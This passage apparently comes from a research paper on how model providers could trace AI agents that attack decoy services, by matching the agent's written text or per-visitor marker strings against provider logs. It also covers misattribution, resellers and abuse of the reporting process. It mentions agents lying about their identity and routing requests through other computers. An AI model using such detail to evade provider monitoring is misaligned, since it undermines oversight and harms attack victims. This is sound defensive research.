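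At about 90% accuracy, roughly one report in ten would be wrong about the model. This would usually lead to a fruitless search, which is acceptable. But even a correct report doesn't identify the customer, because a popular model and harness may have a huge number of honest users. A provider that closed accounts because they matched the description would make the same mistake as one that acted on a missing client marker.

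The text the agent wrote is a better lead. If a hosted model wrote the log entry, the provider's records should contain the same words, sent to one account shortly before they reached the decoy. The provider could search for them even if the agent lied about its name or the request came through someone else's computer.

The decoy's messages could provide a second match. A harness normally passes the messages it receives to the model, so they become part of its next request to the provider. If the decoy gave each visitor a different invented place name or ticket number, the provider could search for it. Raz and colleagues propose a similar method using marked documents, but theirs checks every upload, while here the provider would search only after a report. A fake key would make a poor marker because some harnesses would hide part of it before it reached the provider.

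None of these studies tested such a search with a provider. It would work only if the provider had kept the text, and some customers pay for services that don't keep it. If the account belonged to a reseller, the provider would need the reseller's records to find the person behind the request. Providers would also have to check that the report was genuine, since somebody could submit a phrase from another person's conversation to find out whose account it came from or to get the account closed.

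A match would show that a particular account's agent had visited the decoy. The customer might still be a researcher or an authorised tester, or the agent might have reached the decoy by accident while doing legitimate work. Unlike the victim, the provider can read the agent's instructions and see what it did before and after the visit. If these records showed a deliberate attack, the provider could close the account, look for other accounts with the same instructions, and warn any other targets named in the records.
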